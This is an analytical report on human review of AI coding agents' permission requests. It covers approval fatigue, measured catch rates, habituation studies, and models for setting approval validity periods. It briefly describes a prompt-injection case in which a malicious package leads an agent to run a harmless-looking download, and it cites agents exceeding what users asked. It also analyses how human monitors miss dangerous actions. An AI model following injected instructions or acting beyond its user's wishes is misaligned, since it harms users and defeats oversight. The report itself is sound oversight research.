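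Microsoft (2023) describes a related measure that filters requests by risk. If a login attempt looks unusual, for example because it comes from an unfamiliar place, the phone shows no notification. The request waits inside the app, where a user who really is logging in can find it. Microsoft reports that this held back more than 6 million notifications, most of them from hackers. An agent's less urgent requests could also wait in a list, which would interrupt the owner less often. But the owner would answer them later, when the information in them was older.

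A refusal can also reveal a problem that needs fixing. CISA advises companies to investigate refused login requests, because the system sends a request only after someone has entered the correct password. Weinert recommends changing the password automatically when a login looks risky and the user hasn't approved it, which stops the attacker from sending more requests. Similarly, when someone refuses an agent's action, the company can find out why the agent proposed it, then correct the agent's instructions or remove access it doesn't need.

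With phishing-resistant keys, an attacker elsewhere can't send the user a request to accept. Under the common standard, FIDO, the user logs in with a physical key or with hardware built into a laptop or phone. CISA's *Implementing Phishing-Resistant MFA* (2022) therefore lists push bombing as "not applicable" to these keys. The Cyber Safety Review Board found hardware-backed FIDO the most resilient method and recommends such a check for each sensitive transaction. This ties the check to the action, so the system doesn't have to ask at regular intervals. A key would prevent a stranger from approving the deletion of the backups, but it would not have helped on the day the noon backup failed, because the right person gave the approval.

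### Push bombing in recent reports

From July 2022 to June 2023, Microsoft observed about 6,000 MFA fatigue attempts per day. A heading in its announcement refers to a tenfold increase in these attacks, but the text beneath it gives a tenfold increase in password attacks instead.

Attackers still use push bombing despite the fixes. According to DomainTools, Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches found it in 14% of social engineering incidents (those in which attackers manipulate people), compared with 57% for phishing. Cisco's security research group, Talos, lists push fatigue among the ways attackers got past multi-factor authentication (MFA) in the cases it handled in 2024. For 2025 it emphasizes "MFA spray" attacks. These seem to be a broader category than push bombing, since the defenses Talos recommends against them include account lockouts and better passwords.

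In 2026, software flaws overtook stolen credentials as the most common way into a company's systems, according to Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026). Push bombing depends on stolen credentials because the attacker needs a working password to trigger the requests. Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) also describes attackers turning to voice calls and other mobile techniques to deceive people. A caller who claims to be from the IT department can explain away an unexpected request and read out the number the user has to type.

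## How fast does careful review wear off?

After dozens of harmless requests from an agent, a person may not notice a harmful one. Vendors and researchers call this decline in attention approval fatigue. It leads people to approve repeated requests without reading them, which lowers the catch rate, the share of harmful requests that a reviewer refuses.

### One dangerous command per session

In August 2026, Anthropic published a direct measurement of the catch rate. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers for what they knew as a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed,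 so approving it did no damage.

Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused the command, a catch rate of 13.6%. Anthropic gave the same commands to the model that reviews actions in auto mode, which blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The announcement gives how often the testers and the model disagreed, and the rest of the table follows by subtraction.

| | Automated reviewer blocked it | Automated reviewer allowed it |
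|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that the model let through, so adding a tester as a second check after the model would have raised the catch rate only from 89% to 89.6%. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the model's, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116.

The testers also did worse as sessions went on. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other requests. The model's refusal rate stayed flat. Anthropic describes developers who answer dozens or hundreds of requests a day, so some of them would reach 50 within a morning.

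The fall from 17% to 5% suggests fatigue, though the study can't fully separate fatigue from differences between people. Each tester saw one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different testers. The announcement doesn't give the size of either group or explain how the study chose when to make the swap. If the timing depended on elapsed time, for example, testers who approved everything immediately would have got through more requests than testers who read each one, so the late group would have contained more fast clickers. The true effect of 50 requests on one person could be smaller or larger than 12 percentage points.

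### Why was the early catch rate so low?

Fatigue within the session can't explain most of the misses. Even early on, testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands. If everyone had stayed as alert as the early group, the overall catch rate would have been 17% instead of 13.6%.

Some testers may have brought the habit of approving from their ordinary work. Others may not have understood the command, a problem that also appears in the accident reports Zhong and colleagues collected. Asking those testers less often would not help them understand it.

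The setting may also have lowered the catch rate. The testers had no files of their own to lose, and some may have assumed that a paid study wouldn't let them break anything. But people often take more care when they know someone is evaluating them. It is hard to say which effect was stronger, and 13.6% is a poor estimate of how often the owner of a production database would catch a command that would delete it.

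The comparison with the model leaves out false alarms. A reviewer who refused everything would have a catch rate of 100%, and the announcement doesn't report how often the testers refused safe requests. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier Anthropic post, reports that the model wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions. In a separate test on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, the model missed 17%, or about nine. Anthropic wrote that for someone who approves every action carefully, changing to the automated reviewer is "arguably a regression". The August study doesn't contradict this, since few of its testers seem to have been reviewing carefully.

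Anthropic had an interest in this result, as it did in its figures on permanent permissions. Simon Willison, an independent programmer who writes about AI tools, accepted the main point anyway. "Confirmation fatigue is real," he wrote, adding that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not make them safe. He also noted that the model still let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

Willison's larger doubt was about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads. Anthropic reported that none of 720 such attacks had succeeded against its newest models in auto mode, but Willison wanted more independent confirmation. He described a malicious software package whose instructions tell the agent to download some model files before running a project's tests. The command would look like routine setup, so even an attentive reviewer would probably approve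 it unless they knew the package was malicious.

### What the approval rate can and can't show

Anthropic also reports that in ordinary use, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, up from 93% in the earlier post. The company says this suggests many people are clicking by reflex, though it acknowledges that most requests are probably safe.

The approval rate alone doesn't show how carefully a user reviews requests. Suppose 3% of an agent's requests are bad, and its user reads every request and refuses only the bad ones. That user approves 97%. If only 0.1% of requests are bad and the user refuses 3% at random without reading, the approval rate is still 97%, but the user catches only about 3% of the bad requests. Telling these cases apart requires knowing how many requests were bad, so the study with planted commands is better evidence than the approval rate.

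Anthropic's other comparison is more suggestive. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval before starting work, so they don't say yes to everything. But a plan is written in ordinary language and contains much more to disagree with than a request to list the files in a folder. Users also often reject a plan just to ask for a change.

From May to June 2026, Anthropic had a model grade sessions that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. The model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. A severity of 7 out of 10 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a production database. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm at least that severe that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

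Unlike the controlled study, this evidence comes from real work, but it has weaknesses. The announcement gives no sample size. Auto mode was optional at the time, so the two groups may have differed in their users and tasks. Nearly half of active users had rules that let some commands run without asking for approval, so in some "manual" sessions nobody may have been asked to approve the harmful action. Both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If the safety systems flagged auto-mode sessions 2.6 times as often, the two modes would have had the same overall rate of serious harm.

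### What developers say, and what they do

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August and then surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Just under half of the 107 said they read permission requests carefully, a third said they skim them, and a fifth said they approve by default (people could choose more than one answer). A third also said they had become less careful over time, which the researchers think is an underestimate because people were describing their own behavior.

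In interviews, practitioners explained why. One had worried about permissions at first, but the requests were all similar, and "after that, I stopped caring". Another complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of a faster tool. A third approved requests without much thought when rushing to finish something.

These answers matter for any system that learns from its user's past approvals. Salerno and colleagues argue that repeated approvals of a command don't show that the user always wants it allowed, because they may reflect habit, tiredness or a deadline. The same person's answers also vary with the situation. In the survey, 77% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, 64% said the same of unexpected requests, and 31% said they are more careful at work than on personal projects. An approval given on a hobby project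 is therefore a poor guide to what the same person would allow on their company's servers.

The participants were volunteers, some recruited through the researchers' own contacts, and people with strong opinions about permissions may have been more likely to respond. Nearly half said they read carefully, but fewer than one in seven of Anthropic's testers refused a dangerous command. The two groups were different people in different settings, but the gap is a reason not to rely on what people say about their own attention.

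Developers who carefully review the code their agents write seem about as likely as other developers to approve agents' actions without close review. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the others it was 67%, a difference too small to draw conclusions from in a sample of this size. Developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve without close review than those who hadn't (70% against 43%). Wu and colleagues suggest that heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more actions, although the difference remained after they adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

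Developers who checked the line-by-line changes in the code were an exception. They were less likely to carelessly approve four kinds of sensitive action, including destructive commands and access to secrets. The researchers attribute this to the list of changes, which gives the person something concrete to check.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people over about seven months of 2025. Each reviewed at least ten code changes written by AI agents for public software projects, for a total of 11,429 reviews. From the early half of each person's reviews to the late half, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and requests for changes fell by half. From the first tenth to the last, the approval rate rose from 28% to 42%, and comments on specific lines fell by 22%.

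Agents improved during 2025, so some of this could be a reasonable response to better code. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct measure of code quality. They lean towards habituation because the people who became more approving also commented less, and because approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the period. The second point is weak evidence, since better AI code would produce the same pattern. Reviewers' median response time also rose, from 3.9 hours early in the period to 13.5 hours late in it, probably because the queue of requests had grown.

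Even at the end, these reviewers approved fewer than half of the changes. Reviewing code takes longer than answering a permission request, and the habit of reading seems to fade much more gradually among code reviewers.

### Habituation, and what a night's rest restores

Researchers studied habituation to warnings long before coding agents existed. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) measured it in two experiments, one in a brain scanner and one on people's own phones.

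In the scanner experiment, 15 people came in at the same time on five consecutive days. Each day they looked at 260 images, most of them security warnings, for three seconds each, while the researchers recorded their brain activity and eye movements. Each warning appeared four times a day. Activity in the parts of the brain that process images fell with each repeat, and so did the number of points where people's eyes stopped, which went from about 9.1 per image on the first day to 7.4 on the fifth.

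Attention partly recovered overnight. Within a day, people made an estimated 0.76 fewer eye stops on the fourth showing than on the first, or about a quarter of a stop fewer with each repeat. The next morning, they regained 0.37, roughly half. The rest carried over, so the decline built up over the week. In the brain scans, the overnight recovery was clear on days two to four but no longer detectable on day five.

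The phone experiment measured whether people obeyed warnings, not just whether they looked at them. For three weeks, 102 students installed and rated three apps each weekday from an app store that the researchers had secretly built. Before each installation, the store listed the permissions the app requested. The students were told to reject any app that requested one of four dangerous permissions, such as deleting their photos, and had to pass a quiz on the four before they started. They saw about five of these lists a day.

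The students rejected 87% of the dangerous apps at the start and 64% after three weeks. Among those whose warnings always looked the same, the rate fell to 55%. It was still 76% among the others, for whom the store kept changing the warning's colors, symbols and movements.

The paper's statistical model also gives a speed. For a typical student with unchanging warnings, the odds of rejecting a dangerous app after *n* warnings were about

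8 × e^(−0.027*n*)

so they halved roughly every 26 warnings. That means a catch rate of 89% at the start, 80% after 25 warnings, 68% after 50 and 54% after 71, which is about how many each student saw in the three weeks. With a 15-minute standing approval, an agent would reach 71 requests early on the third day.

Applying the formula directly to agents would be risky because the students saw only five warnings a day, with a night's rest after each five. A break of a day or more roughly doubled the odds of a correct refusal, so the accuracy of people who see the same number of warnings in three days may well fall faster.

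The students' catch rate also started far higher than that of Anthropic's testers, at 87% against 17%. The students knew which four things to refuse, their own phones seemed to be at risk, and more than a third of the warnings they saw listed a dangerous permission. Anthropic's testers had none of these advantages. The two studies aren't similar enough for a precise comparison, but the difference at the start is much larger than the effect of fatigue in either study. This suggests telling people what to look for could improve the catch rate more than sending them fewer requests.

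### Repeated reminders in medicine

Doctors have had computer alerts for decades, and they ignore most of them. One common explanation is desensitization, where people get used to an alert by seeing it repeatedly. The other is overload, where they get too many alerts at once and too few are useful. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested both explanations in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, using the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City from January 2010 to June 2013.

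The records contained almost 1.3 million reminders, for example that a patient was due for a vaccine or a cancer screening. About a quarter were repeats, which the same clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. A clinician's likelihood of accepting reminders dropped by 30% for each additional reminder per visit, and by 10% for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of repeats. These are relative changes, so a clinician who accepted 20% of reminders would accept about 14% with one more per visit. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference.

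Once a clinician had dismissed a reminder, they dismissed repeats of it for the same patient 88% of the time.

The researchers found no sign of desensitization. They looked at six newly launched reminders, expecting acceptance to peak and then decline as the novelty wore off. Only a flu vaccine reminder followed that pattern, probably because many patients had already had the vaccine elsewhere by late in the season. Six reminders is a small sample, and clinicians who were already receiving thousands a year may have been giving them too little attention for it to fall much further. Still, this result seems to conflict with the phone experiment, where people did get worse with each warning.

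The study by Ancker and colleagues applies more specifically to re-approval. Sending the backup owner a second message with unchanged text is equivalent to repeating a reminder for the same patient. The study suggests that such a message tends to get the same answer as before, and that a high share of repeats lowers responses to all the other messages. A new alert with new information may do no harm.

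The study was observational, so clinicians with many reminders may have differed in other ways from those with few. "Accept" also means something different in the two settings, because accepting a reminder gives a doctor extra work, while approving an agent's request saves a tired user some. Many dismissals were probably correct, since the record can't include everything a doctor knows about a patient.

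### Rare problems are easy to miss

People also miss things more often when those things are rare. In a 2005 study by Wolfe and colleagues, described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Later experiments found the same effect with mammograms, road hazards and X-ray images of baggage. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that radiologists and airport security officers show it too.

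People miss far more targets when the targets are rarer still. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players look for illegal items. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

Shorter validity windows push an agent's requests in this direction because the agent asks more often, while the number of harmful changes depends mostly on the world. Suppose that once a month, or once every 20 eight-hour working days, a renewal comes up that the person ought to refuse.

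| Length of standing approval | Requests in 20 days | Share the person ought to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 40 | 2.5% |
| 1 hour | 160 | 0.6% |
| 15 minutes | 640 | 0.16% |

The extra 600 requests contain no additional problems, so the one real problem becomes 16 times as rare. At 0.16% of requests, it is close to the range in which the game's players missed nearly three quarters of the items. Those percentages may not carry over from X-ray images to permission requests, but the extra requests make the problem rarer even if the person never gets tired.

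Researchers still disagree about why people miss rare targets. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis of 29 publications, describes the leading account, which uses signal detection theory. The theory separates how well someone can tell a target from everything else (sensitivity) from how much evidence they want before reporting one (the criterion). On this account, as targets become rare, sensitivity stays about the same, but people demand more evidence.

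For example, a reviewer with a sensitivity of 2 on the usual scale and a neutral criterion refuses 84% of harmful requests and 16% of harmless ones. Over the 640 requests in the table, that is about 100 needless refusals. If the reviewer raises the criterion by one unit, needless refusals fall to about 15 and the catch rate falls to 50%, even though the reviewer is just as good at recognizing harm as before. Because harmful requests are so rare, the higher criterion is the right choice for minimizing the total number of mistakes. It is the wrong choice only if one missed deletion does much more harm than 85 needless refusals.

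Feedback seems to strengthen the shift. Caruso and colleagues report that in several tasks, people became more reluctant to call something a target when they were told after each answer whether it was right, since they kept learning that there had been nothing to find. An agent's user gets this kind of feedback all day, each time they approve a request and nothing bad happens.

Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. Their 60 participants looked for a letter T among Ls in 1,420 displays, with a T in either 10% or 50% of them. After a quarter of the displays, participants reported whether they had been thinking about the task or something else. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the difference in how often people missed rare and common targets. This finding relies on people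 reporting their own thoughts, and the task was much duller than supervising an agent.

The two explanations call for different remedies. A reviewer whose mind has drifted needs fewer requests or more breaks, while one who has stopped expecting trouble needs a reason to expect it. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which a short burst of frequent targets, with feedback, made people more willing to report rare ones afterwards. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) similarly proposes planting known-bad requests among the real ones that agents make. This is meant to measure how many the human reviewers catch, but knowing that some requests are tests also gives a reviewer a reason to keep reading, although the tests add to the number of requests to review.

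### Warnings that people do heed

People still heed some warnings. Akhawe and Felt's large field study of browser warnings (2013) found that most users turned back when they saw a malware or phishing warning. In the phone experiment, the students still rejected most of the dangerous apps after three weeks and about 70 warnings.

In both cases the person knew what the danger was. A browser warning states that the site ahead may be harmful, and the students had memorized the four dangerous permissions. A coding agent's request usually shows a command, and the user has to work out whether it is dangerous. The request also looks the same whether the command lists some files or deletes them. Most people in the survey by Salerno and colleagues said they pay more attention when a request is unexpected or clearly risky, which is consistent with this. An agent that asked only in such cases might keep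 its user's attention for a long time, but none of these studies tested that with agents.

### The experiment nobody in these studies ran

None of these studies varied the validity window either. Anthropic's testers differed in how many requests they had seen. Yan's comparison of permission designs with 113 participants, which Salerno and colleagues summarize, varied who or what made the decision. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) varies how often an agent asks, but its reviewer is simulated. The closest experiment with people may be a 2014 study by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues, listed in a review by Vance and colleagues. They showed people a dialog box at four different frequencies and then changed its message. When the box appeared more often, the share of people who noticed the change at once fell to about a third.

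That experiment supports the general worry about short windows, but it had no approvals that could go stale, so it measured only the burden of asking and not the benefit. A proper test would randomly assign people to windows of, say, 15 minutes, one hour or four hours, and have them supervise agents on their own projects for several weeks, during which some facts would change in ways that should change their answers. The researchers would need to record the harmful renewals people approved, the harmful actions that went ahead under an unexpired approval, and who gave up and switched to a permanent approval. Until someone does this, anyone calculating a good window has to take the rate at which careful review declines from app permissions, medical reminders or a single coding study.

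## Can a best validity period be calculated?

A formula can calculate a best period from estimates of how often the facts change, how much damage an outdated approval does, how much of a burden each request is, and how likely the person is to notice a problem. The last is the hardest to estimate because it may depend on the period. The models below are illustrations that use round numbers for easy arithmetic, so their results are not recommendations for any real system.

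### A one-time approval used after a delay

Take an approval for a single action, which the agent carries out some time later. Let λ (lambda) be the drift rate, the average number of times per hour that something happens that would change the person's answer. If drift is equally likely at every moment and never reverses, the chance that the approval is out of date after a delay of *D* hours is

1 − e^(−λ*D*)

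where e is about 2.718. With λ = 0.01, drift happens once every 100 hours on average. The chance is then 1% after one hour, 21% after a day and 81% after a week. For the 3 hours 40 minutes in the backup example, it is 3.6%.

Under this formula, the risk of relying on an approval rises gradually with delay. Over short periods, doubling the delay roughly doubles the risk, so the length of the window depends on how much risk the company accepts. At this drift rate, a 1% risk limit allows a one-hour window, and a 0.1% limit allows six minutes.

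A shorter window also leads to more approval requests. Suppose the delay between approval and action averages 10 minutes and follows an exponential distribution, in which most delays are short and a few are long. If the window closes before the agent acts, the agent asks again and a new delay begins. With a window of *T* minutes, the average number of requests per action is 1 ÷ (1 − e^(−*T*/10)).

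| Window | Requests per action | Average age of the approval when used | Chance that it is out of date when used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 2.5 | 2.3 minutes | 0.04% |
| 15 minutes | 1.3 | 5.7 minutes | 0.09% |
| 30 minutes | 1.05 | 8.4 minutes | 0.14% |
| No limit | 1 | 10 minutes | 0.17% |

Shortening the window from 30 minutes to 5 prevents about one outdated action per 1,000 actions and adds about 1.5 approval requests to each action. That is roughly 1,500 extra requests for each outdated action prevented, even if the person reads all of them. If an outdated action costs $10,000, the shorter window is worthwhile only if each extra request costs less than about $7 in time and attention.

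The model makes short windows look better than they are in one respect, because in it the agent can try again and get a shorter delay, while in practice some delays are fixed. If a software build takes eight minutes and has to run between the approval and the release, a five-minute window will expire every time. The agent would keep asking for approval and never be able to act, unless the developer moves the approval request to after the build.

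### Does the risk always grow with age?

Results from Shraga and colleagues suggest that the formula is often wrong to predict that an older approval is always riskier than a newer one. In five simulated control systems, including a network of connected devices and an online marketplace that repairs its own faults, they used a fixed rule to determine whether each action the system's controller proposed was acceptable at the time. They then reapplied the rule to the same action, using the system's recorded state some steps later. After eight steps, the verdict had changed for 5.3% to 48.4% of actions, depending on the system.

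The share of changed verdicts clearly rose with age only in the marketplace, from 16.5% after one step to 32.7% after eight. Even there, the formula fits badly, because a constant drift rate that gives 16.5% after one step would give 76% after eight.

In two other systems, the share was already near 48% after one step and then barely moved. Conditions may have been switching back and forth between acceptable and unacceptable, since the count includes actions that went from bad to good, but the study doesn't establish the cause. Shortening the window in such a system achieves little, because an approval is almost as unreliable after one step as after eight.

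These were simulations of machines, and a step doesn't correspond to a fixed number of minutes, so the percentages don't measure how fast an office approval goes out of date. But they show that anyone who wants to use a constant drift rate should first check that older approvals are worse.

### A standing approval with regular renewals

Now take a standing approval that the person has to renew every *W* hours. The drift rate λ means the same as before, and three more quantities matter:

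- *h* is the harm per hour while the agent works under an outdated approval.
- *c* is the cost of each request, including the interruption.
- *q* is the catch rate, here the chance that the person refuses a renewal after drift has happened.

On average, drift happens halfway through a window, so it does harm for *W*/2 hours before the next renewal. Each time the person misses the drift at a renewal, the harm continues for another *W* hours. A person with catch rate *q* misses it 1/*q* − 1 times on average before catching it. The outdated approval therefore stays in use for an average of *W*(1/*q* − 1/2) hours, which I call the exposure.

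Drift happens λ times per hour and requests cost *c*/*W* per hour, so the total cost per hour is about

*hλW*(1/*q* − 1/2) + *c*/*W*

The formula is a good approximation when drift is rare compared with the time it takes to catch it. A longer window raises the first term and lowers the second, and the total is lowest when the two are equal:

*W* = √( *c* ÷ (*hλ*(1/*q* − 1/2)) )

Suppose an outdated approval does $200 of harm per hour, a request costs $1, and λ is still 0.01. If the person catches every problem (*q* = 1), the best *W* is one hour. If *q* is fixed at 0.17, the rate Anthropic measured early in its testers' sessions, the best *W* is about 18 minutes. The person then gets 26 requests in an eight-hour day instead of eight.

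Poor review alone is therefore a reason to ask for renewal more often, because a weak reviewer needs more chances to notice the problem. The table gives the total cost per hour for three renewal periods.

| Renewal period | Every problem caught | 17% caught at each renewal |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | $4.25 | $6.69 |
| 1 hour | $2.00 | $11.76 |
| 4 hours | $4.25 | $43.31 |

Validity periods of 15 minutes and four hours are equally bad with a perfect reviewer, but four hours is far worse with a weak one, although the approximation overstates the weak reviewer's four-hour figure by about a fifth.

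Computer engineers use the same square-root rule to choose how often a long calculation saves its progress. If it crashes, it loses only the work done since the last save. Daly (2006), in *A higher order estimate of the optimum checkpoint interval for restart dumps*, gives the rule Young proposed in 1974, in which the best interval is the square root of (2 × the time a save takes × the average time between failures). Engineers have relied on this rule for fifty years, according to *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (2024). The approval formula is the same rule when *q* = 1. The 100 hours between drifts replace the average time between failures, and *c*/*h*, the 18 seconds in which an outdated approval does $1 of harm, replaces the time a save takes.

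The rule works even with rough estimates. A window twice or half the best length raises the total loss by only 25%, and because the rule takes a square root, a fourfold error in λ changes the window by only a factor of two. The rule becomes inaccurate when failures are very frequent. In Daly's example, a save takes five minutes. With 24 hours between failures, Young's rule gives an interval of 120 minutes and Daly's more exact method gives 117. With 15 minutes between failures, Young's rule gives about 12 minutes and Daly's method about 9.

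### Is a second look really a second chance?

The 18-minute result assumes that every renewal gives the person a new 17% chance of noticing the problem. But the catch rate could also be 17% because only 17% of harmful changes are visible in the request, and the person always catches those. In that case, more frequent requests would let the person catch the visible changes sooner, but they would still miss the other 83%.

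Engineers who test safety equipment make this distinction. *Imperfect Proof-Testing*, a set of teaching slides by Rausand and Lundteigen, divides dangerous faults into those that a routine test can reveal and those that may stay hidden until a full overhaul. Similarly, a test that closes a shutdown valve only partway, so that the plant can keep running, can detect only some of the faults that a full closure would.

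Applying their division to approvals changes the best renewal period to √(2*c* ÷ (*hλq*)). At a catch rate of *q* = 0.17, this gives about 2.4 hours, compared with 18 minutes under the other assumption.

Under the second assumption, the choice of window hardly matters. The requests and the visible drift together cost less than $1 per hour, while the hidden drift costs about $30 per hour, even if a thorough review every 40 working hours finds all of it. The company would gain much more from improving that review, or from showing more of the relevant facts in each request, than from adjusting the window.

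The truth probably lies between the two assumptions. The doctors' habit of dismissing repeated reminders suggests it is closer to the second. A renewal request with unchanged text would fit that assumption exactly.

The person or the system may also have other signs that something has changed. De Angelis, Garg and Zhou (2022), in *A quickest detection problem with false negatives*, study an observer who watches a noisy signal for free and can pay for an inspection, which may miss the problem. If the inspection is less accurate, the observer should wait until their suspicion is stronger before the first one. In the paper's numerical examples, the observer should also repeat a less accurate inspection sooner after a negative result, because that result provides little reassurance.

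This suggests asking a weak reviewer only when something looks wrong, and then asking more than once, which supports basing expiry on observed changes. But De Angelis and colleagues also assume that each inspection is a fresh chance to catch the problem, and repeating a request won't help if it leaves out the important fact.

### When more requests lower the catch rate

So far, *q* has stayed the same however often the agent asks. In practice it may fall as requests become more frequent, because people stop reading carefully and because real problems become rarer among the requests. Let *r* = 1/*W* be the number of requests per hour, and suppose that

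*q* = 1 ÷ (1 + *r*²)

This curve is invented. It makes the exposure equal to *W*/2 + 1/*W* hours.

| Renewal period | Catch rate | Average time an outdated approval stays in use |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 6% | 4.1 hours |
| 30 minutes | 20% | 2.25 hours |
| 1 hour | 50% | 1.5 hours |
| 1.4 hours | 67% | 1.4 hours |
| 4 hours | 94% | 2.25 hours |

Exposure is lowest with a renewal period of about 1.4 hours, even if requests place no burden on the person. With a 15-minute period, the person has many more chances to catch the problem but misses so many of them that an outdated approval lasts almost three times as long.

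Shortening the window generally makes the person catch problems later if *q* falls faster than *r* rises. For example, this happens if the agent asks twice as often and the catch rate drops by more than half. For a good reviewer, a slightly smaller drop is enough. When requests double, someone who catches 80% of problems does worse if their catch rate falls below 50%, and someone who catches 17% does worse if it falls below about 9%.

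The conclusion changes if the catch rate falls more slowly as requests become more frequent. With *q* = 1 ÷ (1 + *r*), the catch rate is still 50% at one request per hour, but it falls only to 20% at four per hour. Exposure is then 1 + *W*/2 hours, so a shorter window always reduces it, but never below one hour.

The next table uses the same drift rate, harm and cost per request throughout and changes only the assumption about the reviewer.

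| Assumption about review | Best renewal period |
|---|---|
| The person catches every problem | 1 hour |
| Each renewal has a separate 17% chance | 18 minutes |
| 17% of problems are visible and the rest never are | 2.4 hours |
| The catch rate is 1 ÷ (1 + *r*) | 1 hour |
| The catch rate is 1 ÷ (1 + *r*²) | 1.7 hours |

The longest of these periods is eight times the shortest, so companies that agree about drift, harm and cost could still choose very different periods because they disagree about attention.

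Results from Anthropic's testers allow a rough check on whether backfiring is realistic. Suppose their catch rate fell from 17% to 5% entirely because requests rose from one per hour to four. Exposure would drop slightly, from 5.4 hours to 4.9, because the number of requests rose by a factor of 4 while the catch rate fell by a factor of 3.4. The extra requests would still raise the total cost from $11.76 per hour to $13.75. If the catch rate had fallen below about 4.5%, exposure would have risen too. But the study counted earlier requests in a session, not requests per hour, so it can't show whether a real team's catch rate would fall below that threshold.

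The catch rate may also fall when requests are too rare. *Scheduling a Human Channel* (2018) models an operator who performs worse with either too little or too much work, a pattern known in psychology as the Yerkes–Dodson law. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) assumes a similar pattern, in which a person improves during a short warm-up and then declines. Someone who sees one approval request a month may not remember what a normal one looks like. If so, a very long window has another disadvantage besides the time it leaves for drift.

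### Several agents and one reviewer

A person's attention depends on all the requests they receive, and many people now supervise several agents. Suppose that one person renews the standing approvals of ten agents, and that the catch rate is 1 ÷ (1 + *r*²), where *r* now counts the requests from all ten. Exposure is lowest when the person renews each approval about every 14 hours, ten times the period for a single agent, so they still receive about 0.7 requests per hour in total.

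A team that cared only about its own agent would choose a much shorter period, about one hour if the other nine agents stayed at 14 hours. Its agent's exposure would fall from 14 hours to about 3, but the person's catch rate would drop from 67% to 28%, and the exposure of each of the other nine agents would rise from 14 hours to about 43. A period that looks best for one agent can therefore be bad for the company, and the team that chose it would not see the damage.

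*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) proves a related result for agents that need missing information. Each agent can search for the information, ask a person who is only sometimes available, or continue with other parts of its task. The best choice for one agent depends on the questions the other agents have waiting, so no rule that looks at each task separately is always optimal.

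Their own method estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other by sharing the person. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, its penalty was on average within 0.07% of the lowest possible, and 18% to 31% below that of three common rules. The model has separate penalties for interrupting the person and for the time they take to answer, which is more realistic than a single *c*. But it assumes every answer is correct, however many questions the person has already handled.

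A request also causes more delay when the reviewer is busy. In the model in *Queue & AI* (2026), every minute spent checking one piece of AI work delays everything behind it in the queue. The reviewer glances at each draft, judges how likely it is to contain an error, and checks it properly only if the risk is high enough. That threshold rises as the queue gets longer and falls as missed errors become more harmful. A busy reviewer's catch rate can therefore fall even if they aren't tired, because skipping some checks is a sensible way to use limited time. In that case, shortening the queue would raise the catch rate, but giving the reviewer a break would not.

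Another option is to control when requests reach the reviewer. *Maximally Stabilizing Task Release Control Policy for a Dynamical Queue* (2009) considers a worker whose speed depends on how busy they have recently been. It proves that a rule that releases the next task only when the worker's recent load has fallen below a set level can handle the highest possible rate of incoming work without letting the queue grow forever. A harness could similarly hold back renewals until the reviewer has rested. However, the paper's worker slows down under load but doesn't make more mistakes. Holding back a renewal would also leave the old approval in force for longer, unless the agent stopped work while it waited.

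### Actions that get only one review

A low catch rate matters more when the agent can't undo the action. Under a standing approval, a missed problem keeps doing harm, but the reviewer can stop it at a later renewal. A reviewer who catches 17% of problems at each renewal will have caught a given problem 53% of the time by the fourth renewal and 89% of the time by the twelfth.

A reviewer would not get repeated chances to stop the deletion of the backups, because only a request between the noon backup's failure and the deletion could have revealed the problem. A reviewer who catches 17% of problems would let 83% of such deletions go ahead, and a second request after the deletion would come too late.

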